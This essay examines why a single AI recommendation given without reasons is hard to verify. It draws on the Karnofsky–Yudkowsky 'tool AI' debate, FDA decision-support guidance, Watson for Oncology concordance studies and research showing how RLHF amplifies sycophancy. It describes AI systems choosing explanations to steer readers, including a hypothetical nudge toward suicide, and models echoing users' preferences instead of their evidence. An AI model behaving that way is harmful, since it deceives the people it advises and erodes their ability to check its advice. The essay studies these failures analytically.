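# Why an AI recommendation is hard to trust when it comes as one option without reasons

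## What a recommendation without alternatives or reasons leaves unchecked

Software now recommends treatments to doctors, routes to drivers and job candidates to employers. Some programs show a scored list of options or name the guideline behind their advice. Others make a *bare recommendation*, which is a single option with no alternatives or reasons. The person who receives it can follow it or ignore it but has very little to check it against. They cannot tell whether it is the best option available or only the one that people in their position would have approved anyway.

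Take an invented case. A doctor is treating a 68-year-old man with a prostate tumour that has not spread. He could have surgery, he could have radiotherapy, or the doctor could monitor the tumour and treat it only if it grows. She enters his age, test results and medical history into a decision-support program, and the program prints one word: "Radiotherapy". To judge that word she would need to know:

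- which options the program compared, since the programmers may have left monitoring out;
- which *objective* it ranked them by, meaning the measure of a good result, such as survival, cost or time in hospital;
- how far apart the options scored;
- what evidence the scores came from, and whether the patients in it resembled this one.

The printed word supplies none of this. Each row of the table below, with made-up figures, would lead the program to print it.

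| Objective and situation | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year survival, clear lead | 78% | 90% | 75% |
| Ten-year survival, near tie | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Ten-year survival, monitoring left out | 89% | 90% | no score |
| Cost to the hospital, lowest wins | $31,000 | $22,000 | $26,000 |

If radiotherapy has a clear lead in survival, a doctor who overrides the program and operates lowers the man's chance of survival by twelve percentage points. If the treatments are only one point apart, his own view of the side effects should decide the choice. If nobody scored monitoring, it might have been the best option. If the program ranked the treatments by cost, its recommendation doesn't show which one would help him live longer.

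When a program scores every option on a list against an objective, using some data, and prints only the best option, its output leaves out the list, the objective, the data and the scores. It also leaves out how the other options ranked. If the program compares three treatments and prints "Radiotherapy", either of the other two could have come second.

If the program applies a published formula, the doctor can recover the missing information by looking up the formula and redoing the calculation for all three treatments. She cannot do this with an *opaque system*, one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, but she still has to treat the patient. *Reliance* means acting on a system's recommendation, whereas *trust* is an attitude towards the system, so a doctor with a full waiting room may rely on a program she does not trust. *Over-reliance* is following a recommendation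 when it is wrong, and a bare recommendation gives her no way to tell beforehand whether she is doing that.

### Good, best, and best by what measure

When the program prints only the word "radiotherapy", the reader cannot tell whether it is a good option for this man, whether it is the best one, or whether the program ranked the treatments by the right objective. These three questions need different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

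A doctor can judge whether radiotherapy is good by comparing that single treatment with a standard, such as whether it should do this patient more good than harm. Her training and the published guidelines will often let her decide this without the program.

The claim that radiotherapy is the best option is a claim about every available treatment. The *best option* is the available option that scores highest on the stated objective, whether or not anyone recognises it. One better treatment would refute the claim, so to confirm it she needs either a score for every alternative or an argument that none could do better. She can't get either from knowledge of radiotherapy alone, however deep.

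She cannot tell from the scores whether the objective is right. If the man would accept a slightly higher risk of dying to avoid incontinence, a ranking by survival could be accurate and still be the wrong advice for him. Even with the right measure, the best of the three treatments may not be good, because all three may be poor.

The *approved option* is the one that the user, or the people who trained the system, would already choose or endorse. It is often also the best option, since competent doctors tend to approve of treatments that work, but the doctor can't tell from the screen whether it is. If the doctor was already leaning towards radiotherapy, seeing it recommended will feel like confirmation. Hospitals have used agreement similarly, for example when they compared IBM's Watson for Oncology with the choices of their own specialists. Training can also push a system towards the approved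 option. The clearest example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give the answer the user favours instead of the one its evidence supports.

Whether adding reasons helps depends on the kind of reasons. A *process explanation* describes how the system reached its output, for example that the man's blood test weighed most. Knowing this does little to help the doctor check the recommendation. A *checkable justification* gives reasons that let the user confirm the recommendation without trusting the system. For example, if the program printed the guideline's conditions for preferring radiotherapy to the other two treatments, next to the findings in the man's file that meet them, the doctor could go through them herself.

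### The argument over "tool AI"

The question of what a person can check came up in AI safety in 2012, in a dispute about far more powerful systems. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the safety of AI that could surpass human intelligence. One of his complaints, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between an "agent" and a "tool".

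In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person. He said the summary should include the action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that would also score high on P. His example was Google Maps, which as he understood it scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and consider another. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could likewise display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

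Karnofsky conceded that a tool might misread a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. But he saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive, because neither the calculation nor the summary is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. His summary would also give the doctor most of what she lacks, including the alternative treatments and the predictions behind the ranking.

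Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Much of it is about self-modifying software, the skills a safety team needs, and whether tool AI was such an obvious idea that the institute should have discussed it earlier, but the rest is directly relevant to checking a plan.

Karnofsky had sketched his tool in a few lines of pseudocode that run through all possible actions, predict and score the outcome of each, and report the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky first pointed out that route planners do not work this way, because there are far too many routes. A-star search, a standard method, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to skip most of them. A faster variant, weighted A-star, guarantees only that the route's travel time is within a known factor of the shortest possible. If that factor is 1.5 and the program prints a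 60-minute route, the fastest route could take as little as 40 minutes, but a driver who sees only the printed route does not learn the factor.

His other example was the Rubik's Cube. A program can accurately count the moves in every solution it examines and still not find the shortest one. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Scoring options accurately therefore does not show that the best one was among them. For open-ended problems, Yudkowsky expected at best a good answer, which would depend partly on the objective and partly on which answers are easy for the search to generate.

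This matters little for the doctor's program, which can score three treatments in an instant, but it quickly matters more as the number of options grows. Five drugs, each at one of four dose levels, make 1,024 possible regimens, and varying the timing multiplies that number further.

The last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode is a command to report the leading action, and Yudkowsky thought this concealed the hard problem of explaining the recommendation. Even showing all the reasons for a recommendation may not help. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that a formula has rated. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify by reading it that the protein will fold as the system predicts. A laboratory could make the protein and test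 it, but that checks the outcome, and only after someone has decided to act.

Yudkowsky argued that the natural fix, requiring plans that people can understand, still leaves the explanation to be checked, because the system may select it for its effect on the reader. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies, with near certainty, that death is soon and unavoidable. The reply is easy to understand, but the system chose it because it predicted that the patient would respond by suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. Scoring the system on how good the final result is could lead it to make false statements that steer people towards whatever it counts as good. Scoring it on how happy the user is would reward it for persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one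 of these failures was certain.

He said the design had four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had specified how they would work: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds a good option without trying them all, and a function that explains the result. The first three roughly match the doctor's questions. If the system misunderstands what the user wants, it pursues the wrong objective. A faulty model of the world makes a bad treatment look good, and a faulty planner misses the best one. The doctor relies on the explaining function to detect these faults, but that function can also be faulty.

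The two men differed most over that explaining function. Karnofsky treated it as display, like drawing a route on a map, while Yudkowsky thought it required choosing among possible explanations by a criterion that refers somehow to what the user will believe. Karnofsky seems right about routes, because the map shows the whole plan and the driver can read it. Yudkowsky's description fits better the more a summary has to leave out. Karnofsky's proposal also depends on a scoring step that programmers can separate from the rest. A language model that answers a treatment question in prose has no such step written into its code, so there may be no table of scores to display. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had thought at length about what is gained when a person "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, and had not got far in saying it precisely.

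### Where the FDA draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and it has had to decide when a doctor can serve as the check on a program. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as the trace of a heart monitor (Criterion 1). It must work from medical information such as test results, records and guidelines (Criterion 2). Its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional (Criterion 3). It must also let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them (Criterion 4). Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before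 selling it.

FDA (2022) interpreted Criterion 3 to exclude bare recommendations. Software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" failed the criterion because, in the agency's view, it directs the professional instead of supporting her. FDA's reason was *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It wrote that a user who gets one selected answer is more likely to accept it as correct without weighing other information, and less likely to look for any.

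In FDA's webinar slides, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a list of treatment options passed Criterion 3, whether or not it was prioritised, but a specific course of treatment or a treatment plan for a specific patient failed. The doctor's program would therefore have failed if it printed only "Radiotherapy" and passed if it printed the three treatments in order of preference, with or without scores. Failing meant that FDA would oversee the software as a device, not that it was banned. If the program passed, the doctor's own review would have had to suffice.

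The law firm Frier Levitt describes a frequent criticism from developers that the rule forced them to add artificial options to tools where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path. The complaint is reasonable, because a list padded with treatments nobody should use leaves the doctor no better off.

FDA revised the text on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another version on January 29. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a specific output or directive still fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The guidance binds neither FDA nor the public. The revised sections on Criteria 3 and 4 no longer contain the argument that a single output invites acceptance. They tie automation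 bias to urgency and the level of automation.

Among the examples that FDA gives for the exception are these:

- Software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics qualifies. It stops qualifying if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.
- Software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies. A version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours does not.
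- Software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a surgical specialist, qualifies. A version for acute back pain after an injury does not.

The exception depends on whether only one option is clinically appropriate, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that FDA does not define how developers should evaluate that. It seems clear that the exception should not apply to the doctor's program, because three treatments are reasonable for her patient. The back-pain example is less clear. That software chooses between at least two pathways, and a developer could argue that only the chosen one is appropriate for any given patient. That may be true, but it is the program's own conclusion, and a doctor who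 sees only one pathway cannot tell whether the patient has no real alternative or has one that the program narrowly rejected.

Another of the agency's examples is better in this respect. The software lists several possible diagnoses when several are plausible, and names just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. A doctor who knows this rule can infer something about how close the alternatives came from the length of the list, but she has to trust that the software applies the rule correctly.

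Criterion 4 still applies in full to software under the exception, and it is the closest the guidance comes to listing the reasons a user should be given. To help software meet it, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended user and the patient population, as well as which inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and why they matter. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data (so that a doctor can judge whether they represent her patients) and the results of clinical studies. The output should include patient-specific information and identify unknowns, such as missing or corrupted values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, though developers may use another approach that achieves the same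 end. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

One of the agency's worked examples is a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient. It gives the doctor the full reports of the clinical studies it used, with a short note on the strength of each study. It also shows which studies most closely match her patient and the basis of the ranking. She could disagree with the ranking on specific grounds, for example because the closest study enrolled much younger patients.

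Of the four things the doctor needs to know, the recommendations under Criterion 4 cover the evidence most fully. They do not explicitly call for the objective, though a description of the method might reveal it and the chemotherapy example comes close. They do not call for scores. The alternatives fall under Criterion 3, where the new exception can remove them. Much of the other recommended information, such as the development data and validation results, describes the program in general. It helps the doctor judge how far to rely on the program across many patients, but is less help in deciding whether radiotherapy is right for this one.

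FDA staff took questions on the revision in March 2026, and the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), shows that the agency leaves much to developers. Software built on a large language model may meet Criterion 4 if it can "sufficiently enable" the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. When asked what kind of usability testing would show that an implementation meets the criterion, FDA said it had no specific recommendations, though it might request such evidence where there was doubt.

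## Why agreement with the user does not show that the option is best

Suppose the doctor has already decided on radiotherapy when the program prints "Radiotherapy". How strongly this agreement suggests that radiotherapy is the best option depends on how often the doctor and the program are each right, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Assume that each patient has exactly one best treatment out of the three. The doctor picks it in 80% of cases and the program picks it in 90%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the program is no more likely to go wrong on the cases she gets wrong than on any others. When either of them goes wrong, the two inferior treatments are equally likely. They can then agree in two ways:

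- Both pick the best treatment, in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases.
- Both pick the same inferior treatment, in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1% of cases.

So out of every 100 cases, the doctor and the program agree in 73, and in 72 of those they have the best treatment. That is about 99%, well above what either manages alone. In the 27 cases where they disagree, the program is right in 18, or about 67%, the doctor is right in 8, and neither is right in 1.

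A second program might pick up the doctor's preference from her notes and print it back to her. It would agree with her in 100% of cases and be right in 80%, because she is right in 80%. She would make the same decisions without it. The table compares these two programs with two others.

| Program | Agrees with the doctor | Right when they agree | Right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 90% of cases, independent errors | 73% | 99% | 67% |
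| Right in 60% of cases, independent errors | 52% | 92% | 25% |
| Right in 90% of cases, uses the same guideline as the doctor | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| Copies the doctor | 100% | 80% | never disagrees |

The copying program has the highest agreement rate and is the only one that gives her no information. A perfect program would agree with her in 80% of cases, because she is wrong in the other 20%. Any program that agrees with her more often than that must repeat some of her mistakes.

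This can happen without any copying, as with the program that uses her guideline. Suppose the guideline is out of date for one patient in ten and leads both the program and the doctor to the same wrong treatment for those patients. The doctor also makes mistakes of her own with another tenth of the patients, while the program makes no others. Their accuracy is still 90% and 80%, but they now agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the treatment is right. When they agree, they are wrong in one case out of nine, compared with one in 73 when their errors were independent. The same would happen if both habitually overlooked monitoring.

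When the program's choice differs from hers, at least one of them is wrong. If she has the independent 90% program, she should usually give way, since it is right in 67% of their disagreements and she is right in 30%. If she has the 60% program, she should keep her own choice, which is right in 67% of disagreements against the program's 25%. But both programs print a single word, so she can't tell from the screen which one the hospital bought. If she thinks the two equally likely, the program is right in 40% of disagreements and she is right in 53%, so it makes sense for her to keep her own choice every time. She then gets no benefit from the 90% program even if that is the one the hospital bought.

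A long run of agreement shouldn't reassure her either. Suppose she starts out thinking she is equally likely to have the independent 90% program, the 60% program or the copying one, and the program agrees with her ten times in a row. The 90% program would do that about 4% of the time, the 60% program almost never, and the copying program always. She should now be about 96% sure that the program is copying her.

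A program's agreement with a doctor is good evidence for an option if the program reached it independently, but no evidence if the program copied her choice. Disagreement shows that either the doctor or the program has made a mistake. Neither is enough to show that the option is best, because the doctor would first have to know which kind of program she is using.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to recommend cancer treatments, and sold it to hospitals around the world. Polonski (2018) reported in *AI trust and AI fears* that when Watson recommended what doctors already had in mind, they saw little value in it, because the treatment stayed the same. When it recommended something else, they typically concluded that Watson wasn't competent. The doctor in the calculation behaves the same way when she doesn't know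 how good her program is. This is reasonable, but it means the hospital pays for advice that doesn't change its doctors' decisions.

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* describes a case that reporters from the medical news outlet STAT saw at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida. Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already flagged for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of them said later that the background material, including journal articles, had given him more confidence in the regimen, but it had not told him anything he didn't already know.

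Polonski also gave the common but misleading explanation that doctors dismissed the unexpected recommendations because Watson's algorithms were too complex for it to explain them. Watson showed considerably more than a bare recommendation. It sorted treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red), and it linked to published studies. But it did not show how it scored those studies, according to Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, so a doctor could open the papers but could not see why one trial counted for more than another.

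The STAT reporters wrote that the recommendations came entirely from the training provided by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, and that the system searched the literature for supporting studies. If so, doctors who read the linked papers were not reading the basis for the recommendations. Polonski also cited MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston as a partner that dropped the programme, but IBM told STAT that the work there was separate from Watson for Oncology.

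Most of the public research on the system measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which its recommendations matched those of a hospital's own specialists. IBM advertised these rates on its website. In one study at Manipal Hospitals in India, researchers compared Watson's output for 638 breast cancer patients with the decisions of the tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 oncologists who review cases every week. The cancer-education charity ecancer reported 90% agreement. That figure counts both the "recommended" and the "for consideration" categories, so a case counted as a match even if the board chose a treatment that Watson ranked second.

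The rates for particular groups of patients were lower than the overall 90%. Watson's recommendations matched the board's in nearly 80% of cases where the cancer had not spread and in 45% where it had. Every patient falls into one of those two groups, so the overall rate could be 90% only if the researchers counted matches more strictly within the groups, presumably by accepting only the "recommended" category. Agreement was 68% in triple-negative breast cancer and 35% in HER2/neu-negative cases. The lead author found this unsurprising because doctors have fewer treatments to choose from in triple-negative disease. A match is more likely when there are fewer options, but a doctor also needs less advice in those cases.

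A later version of the Manipal study reported 93% concordance. Tupasela and Di Nucci quote a critique by the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, who pointed out that this rate excluded a group of breast cancers and depended on people extracting the data in the way Watson needed. The researchers had also calculated concordance twice, which allowed the oncologists to change their preferred treatments.

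Elsewhere the results varied widely. Scientific American reported that agreement reached 96% for some cancers in some countries. Pilot studies at several South Korean hospitals found rates of around 40%. In 2017, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. About 30% of the recommendations matched Danish best practice, about 30% were somewhat similar and 30% were completely different. The hospital decided not to buy the system. In discussions with IBM's team, the oncologists concluded that the rate was low because IBM had coded the system to American treatment guidelines and because the system gave more weight to American studies. One doctor said in an interview that European doctors completely discard some studies that Americans consider important.

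If Watson and the doctors choose the same treatment for 96% of patients, following Watson instead of the doctors can change what happens to at most 4%. A high agreement rate therefore shows that Watson is about as good as the hospital it is compared with, however good that hospital is, and rules out that Watson is much better.

Watson and the Danish doctors agreed in only a third of cases. If each patient had a single best treatment, their accuracy rates can't have averaged more than about 67%. At least one of them was then often wrong, but the agreement rate doesn't show which. If some patients had two equally good treatments, which is common enough in cancer care, the agreement rate doesn't even show that either was often wrong.

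Tupasela and Di Nucci make the point with four imagined cases. If concordance is high, Watson and the oncologists may both be choosing the treatments with the best survival, or both may be choosing worse ones without realising it. If concordance is low, either Watson or the oncologists may be making the mistakes. When both share an error, the doctors gain a false sense of security and the developers conclude that the system must be right. Concordance does not measure patient outcomes, and Tupasela and Di Nucci would prefer studies that do.

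Agreement with experts, or concordance, is a sensible thing to measure if a hospital wants only the treatment that a leading cancer centre would choose, as a small hospital with no specialists of its own might. Some of the Danish doctors thought Watson could be useful in departments with less expertise than theirs. But Tupasela and Di Nucci cite Coiera, who pointed out in a critique of the Manipal study that there were no data on how concordance affected doctors' decisions or how changed decisions affected patients.

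The defence also depends on the experts' choices being good. Watson was trained on the treatment preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, not on which patients lived longer. A concordance study therefore compared Watson's reproduction of those preferences with the choices of another group of doctors.

STAT's reporters sat in on a bladder cancer training session where three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. One oncologist said that there was little evidence and that it was hard to know whether to put a treatment in green without any. On the user's screen, a green label based on this discussion would look the same as one based on a large trial. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, openly acknowledged the bias and defended it, saying that vast experience is the next best thing to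 randomised trials.

### How agreement affects users

People other than doctors also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles from real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. They never learned whether they or the model had been right.

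The experiment began with 20 dates on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly given the same answer. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions by hand so that they agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, depending on the group. In every group the model was right on 14 of the 20.

The majority answer was also right on 14 dates and wrong on six. The model with 100% agreement gave the majority answer every time, so it repeated all six mistakes, much like the copying program above. The model with 40% agreement was right on all six dates that most people got wrong, but wrong on six that most people got right. Participants using that model could therefore have learned from it, but they had no way to tell which of its disagreements to accept.

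All participants then judged ten more dates, which people tended to be unsure about, and every group saw the same predictions. Those who had used the model with 100% agreement were more likely to switch from their own answer to the model's than those who had used the one with 40% agreement, by about half a standard deviation. The more agreement people had seen, the more they followed the model, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, and even as more understandable, although none of the models had explained anything.

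In a second experiment, with 466 new participants, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 dates. Participants then relied on the model more if its accuracy was 80%, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. Those who had used the 80% model relied on it slightly less if it had agreed with them more, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who learn that a model was usually right when it contradicted them may begin to doubt their own ability.

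In Lu and Yin's third experiment, which had 402 participants, people relied less on the model when it contradicted them on dates they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the dates where it agreed with them. If they had been unsure about most of those dates, the contradictions made no measurable difference. Lu and Yin warn that users who feel they know little about a subject may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts them on one of the few points they are sure of.

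People respond in a similar way when two parts of the same advice agree with each other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each car, based on the photographs, the specifications and both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the others saw the two separate verdicts as well. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

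Participants treated it as one anyway, as the figures show:

| What participants did | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice, verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed correct advice, verdicts conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, verdicts conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

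Seeing that the verdicts agreed made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing that they conflicted had almost no effect. Where the verdicts agreed, people caught fewer of the advice's errors, but the share of correct decisions still rose by 3.8 percentage points because the advice was right three times out of four. That rise therefore does not show that the display helped people judge the advice. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars of each kind, so their exact size is uncertain. Across all cars, showing the separate verdicts did not significantly improve decisions.

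Both verdicts also came from the same model, which may miss the same things whether it is given photographs or specifications. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people counted agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after being told not to.

Agreement also affects how capable a system seems. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic with a version of GPT-5. The topics included space exploration, higher taxes on the rich and the use of animals in research. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the topic.

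People who supported a proposal more strongly beforehand rated a model that argued for it as more competent (a correlation of 0.23) and one that argued against it as less competent (−0.20). The correlations for trust were 0.29 and −0.24. These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. But the researchers had assigned the model's opinion at random, so its agreement with a person was not evidence of competence. People also rated a model that shared their opinion as more persuasive, yet they changed their minds more after talking to one that did not. The model they rated lower may have been more useful if the purpose of advice is to correct mistakes.

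Not every experiment finds that agreement increases reliance. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. The researchers trained two algorithms that were each 66% accurate overall but gave opposite answers on some hard cases. By switching between them, they made the advice match the participant's own prediction on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Participants then judged 15 more cases, and the amount of earlier agreement had almost no effect on how often their final prediction matched the algorithm's. There were weak signs that people who had seen five matches relied on the algorithm more than those who had seen one, but nine matches did not increase reliance further.

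The two sets of results may be compatible. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, whereas Lu and Yin's first experiment varied it where people felt confident. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the algorithm was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs, and showed them those probabilities. Their participants therefore had some information about the algorithm's quality, as did those in Lu and Yin's second experiment, where the effect of agreement also disappeared.

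The one clear effect of agreement in the rearrest study was on confidence. Among participants who never learned the outcomes, those who had seen five matches were more confident in their own predictive ability than those who had seen one, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and those who had seen nine were slightly more confident still. Yet on the hard cases, where the matches occurred, participants were right only 45% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The effect disappeared when participants learned the outcomes.

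### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement raises the chance that an option is best only if the user chooses better than someone guessing at random. With three treatments, the doctor would have to pick the best one in more than a third of cases. If she managed only a third, her agreement with the independent program that is right 90% of the time would leave the chance that its recommendation is best at 90%. If she did worse, her agreement would lower that chance. She also has to be skilled at the kind of case at hand, because a program that agrees with her about routine tumours may still be unreliable on rare ones.

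The judgements also have to be independent. The doctor can write down her choice before she looks at the screen, as Lu and Yin's participants did, and her colleagues can keep her preference out of the notes that the program reads. Neither precaution removes mistakes that the program learned from doctors who trained as she did. The matches in Copenhagen are arguably better evidence than a match at Memorial Sloan Kettering would have been, because the Danish oncologists followed different guidelines and distrusted many of the American trials. When their choice matched Watson's, a shared mistake was less likely to be the reason.

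If both conditions hold, the doctor can work out the program's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. Under the assumptions of the opening calculation, the agreement rate is 10% plus 0.7 times the program's accuracy, so a rate of 73% means an accuracy of 90%, and a rate of 52% means 60%. Lu and Yin similarly point out, without using the formula, that people who are almost always right when they feel sure can estimate a model's performance well from agreement alone, provided that the model does equally well on the cases they find hard. The formula fails for the copying program, because an agreement rate of 100% would mean an impossible accuracy of 129%. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false in that case.

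Most real systems will fall somewhere between copying the user and working independently. Suppose a program is right in 90% of cases when it works alone but repeats the doctor's preference half the time. It agrees with her in about 87% of cases, and when it agrees it is right 88% of the time, compared with 99% if it always worked alone. When it disagrees it is right 67% of the time, with or without the copying, because it disagrees only when it has worked alone. In a program like this, copying weakens the evidence from agreement but not from disagreement.

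## How training can favour the option people approve

A program can end up copying its user even if nobody designed it to. Developers train most modern systems by repeatedly adjusting each system's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on what people approve of, training pushes the system towards the approved option, whatever the developers intended.

### Three training signals

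The oldest training signal is imitation, which scores the system on how well it reproduces experts' choices. Suppose a developer has the records of 100 patients much like the 68-year-old man, of whom 70 had radiotherapy and 30 had monitoring. The system gives each treatment a probability, and its score for each patient is usually the logarithm of the probability it gave to the treatment the doctor chose. If it gives radiotherapy probability p, its average score is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. A system that imitates the doctors perfectly therefore gives radiotherapy a probability of 70%, and if it prints only its most likely option, it prints "Radiotherapy" for all 100 patients. The score doesn't take into account how long the patients lived. Watson for Oncology, which was trained by one hospital's doctors, had this limitation.

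In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the system writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will pick, and then adjusts the system so that its answers score highly on the reward model. This rewards an answer for looking good to raters when they rate it. If the answer is one word with no reasons, a rater has little to judge it by except her own opinion of radiotherapy.

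The third signal is a measured outcome. A computer might run the code or check the proof that the system wrote, or a hospital might record which patients survived. The score depends on the result, not on anyone's opinion of the answer.

Developers combine several reward signals in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

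### How a slight preference becomes a firm recommendation

The standard model of human ratings, called Bradley-Terry, gives every answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time.

Leave surgery aside, and suppose that monitoring is the best option for the man. Raters who judged quality alone would give monitoring a reward of 1.5 and radiotherapy 1.0, so they would prefer monitoring in 62% of comparisons. But suppose they already lean towards radiotherapy, and an answer that agrees with them gains 0.8:

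reward = quality + 0.8 × agreement,

where agreement is 1 for radiotherapy and 0 for monitoring. Radiotherapy now has a reward of 1.8 and wins 57% of comparisons. From that 57% the reward model recovers a lead of 0.3 for radiotherapy. The ratings contain nothing that would separate the 0.8 for agreement from the 0.5 that radiotherapy lacks in quality.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a developer trains a system against such a reward. In the usual set-up, training raises the reward but penalises the system for moving far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes. If the system starts out recommending radiotherapy 40% of the time and monitoring 60%, training changes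 the share of radiotherapy as follows:

| Training pressure β | Raters judge quality alone | Raters also reward agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 29% | 47% |
| 5 | 5% | 75% |
| 10 | under 1% | 93% |

Raters favoured radiotherapy only slightly, by 57 to 43, but the system trained on their preferences recommends it 93% of the time. A program that prints only its most likely option would switch to always recommending radiotherapy once β passed about 1.4.

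Developers can also skip the extra training, draw several answers from the system and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*. With five draws, the program prints "Monitoring" only if all five answers are "Monitoring", which happens 8% of the time. It prints "Radiotherapy" the other 92% of the time.

The worse option wins in this example because agreement counts for more than the difference in quality that raters perceive. If that difference were 1.0, training would increase monitoring's lead. The starting point also matters. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a system that starts at 1% for radiotherapy reaches only about 4% at β = 5, so training does little to shift a model that already strongly favours the right answer.

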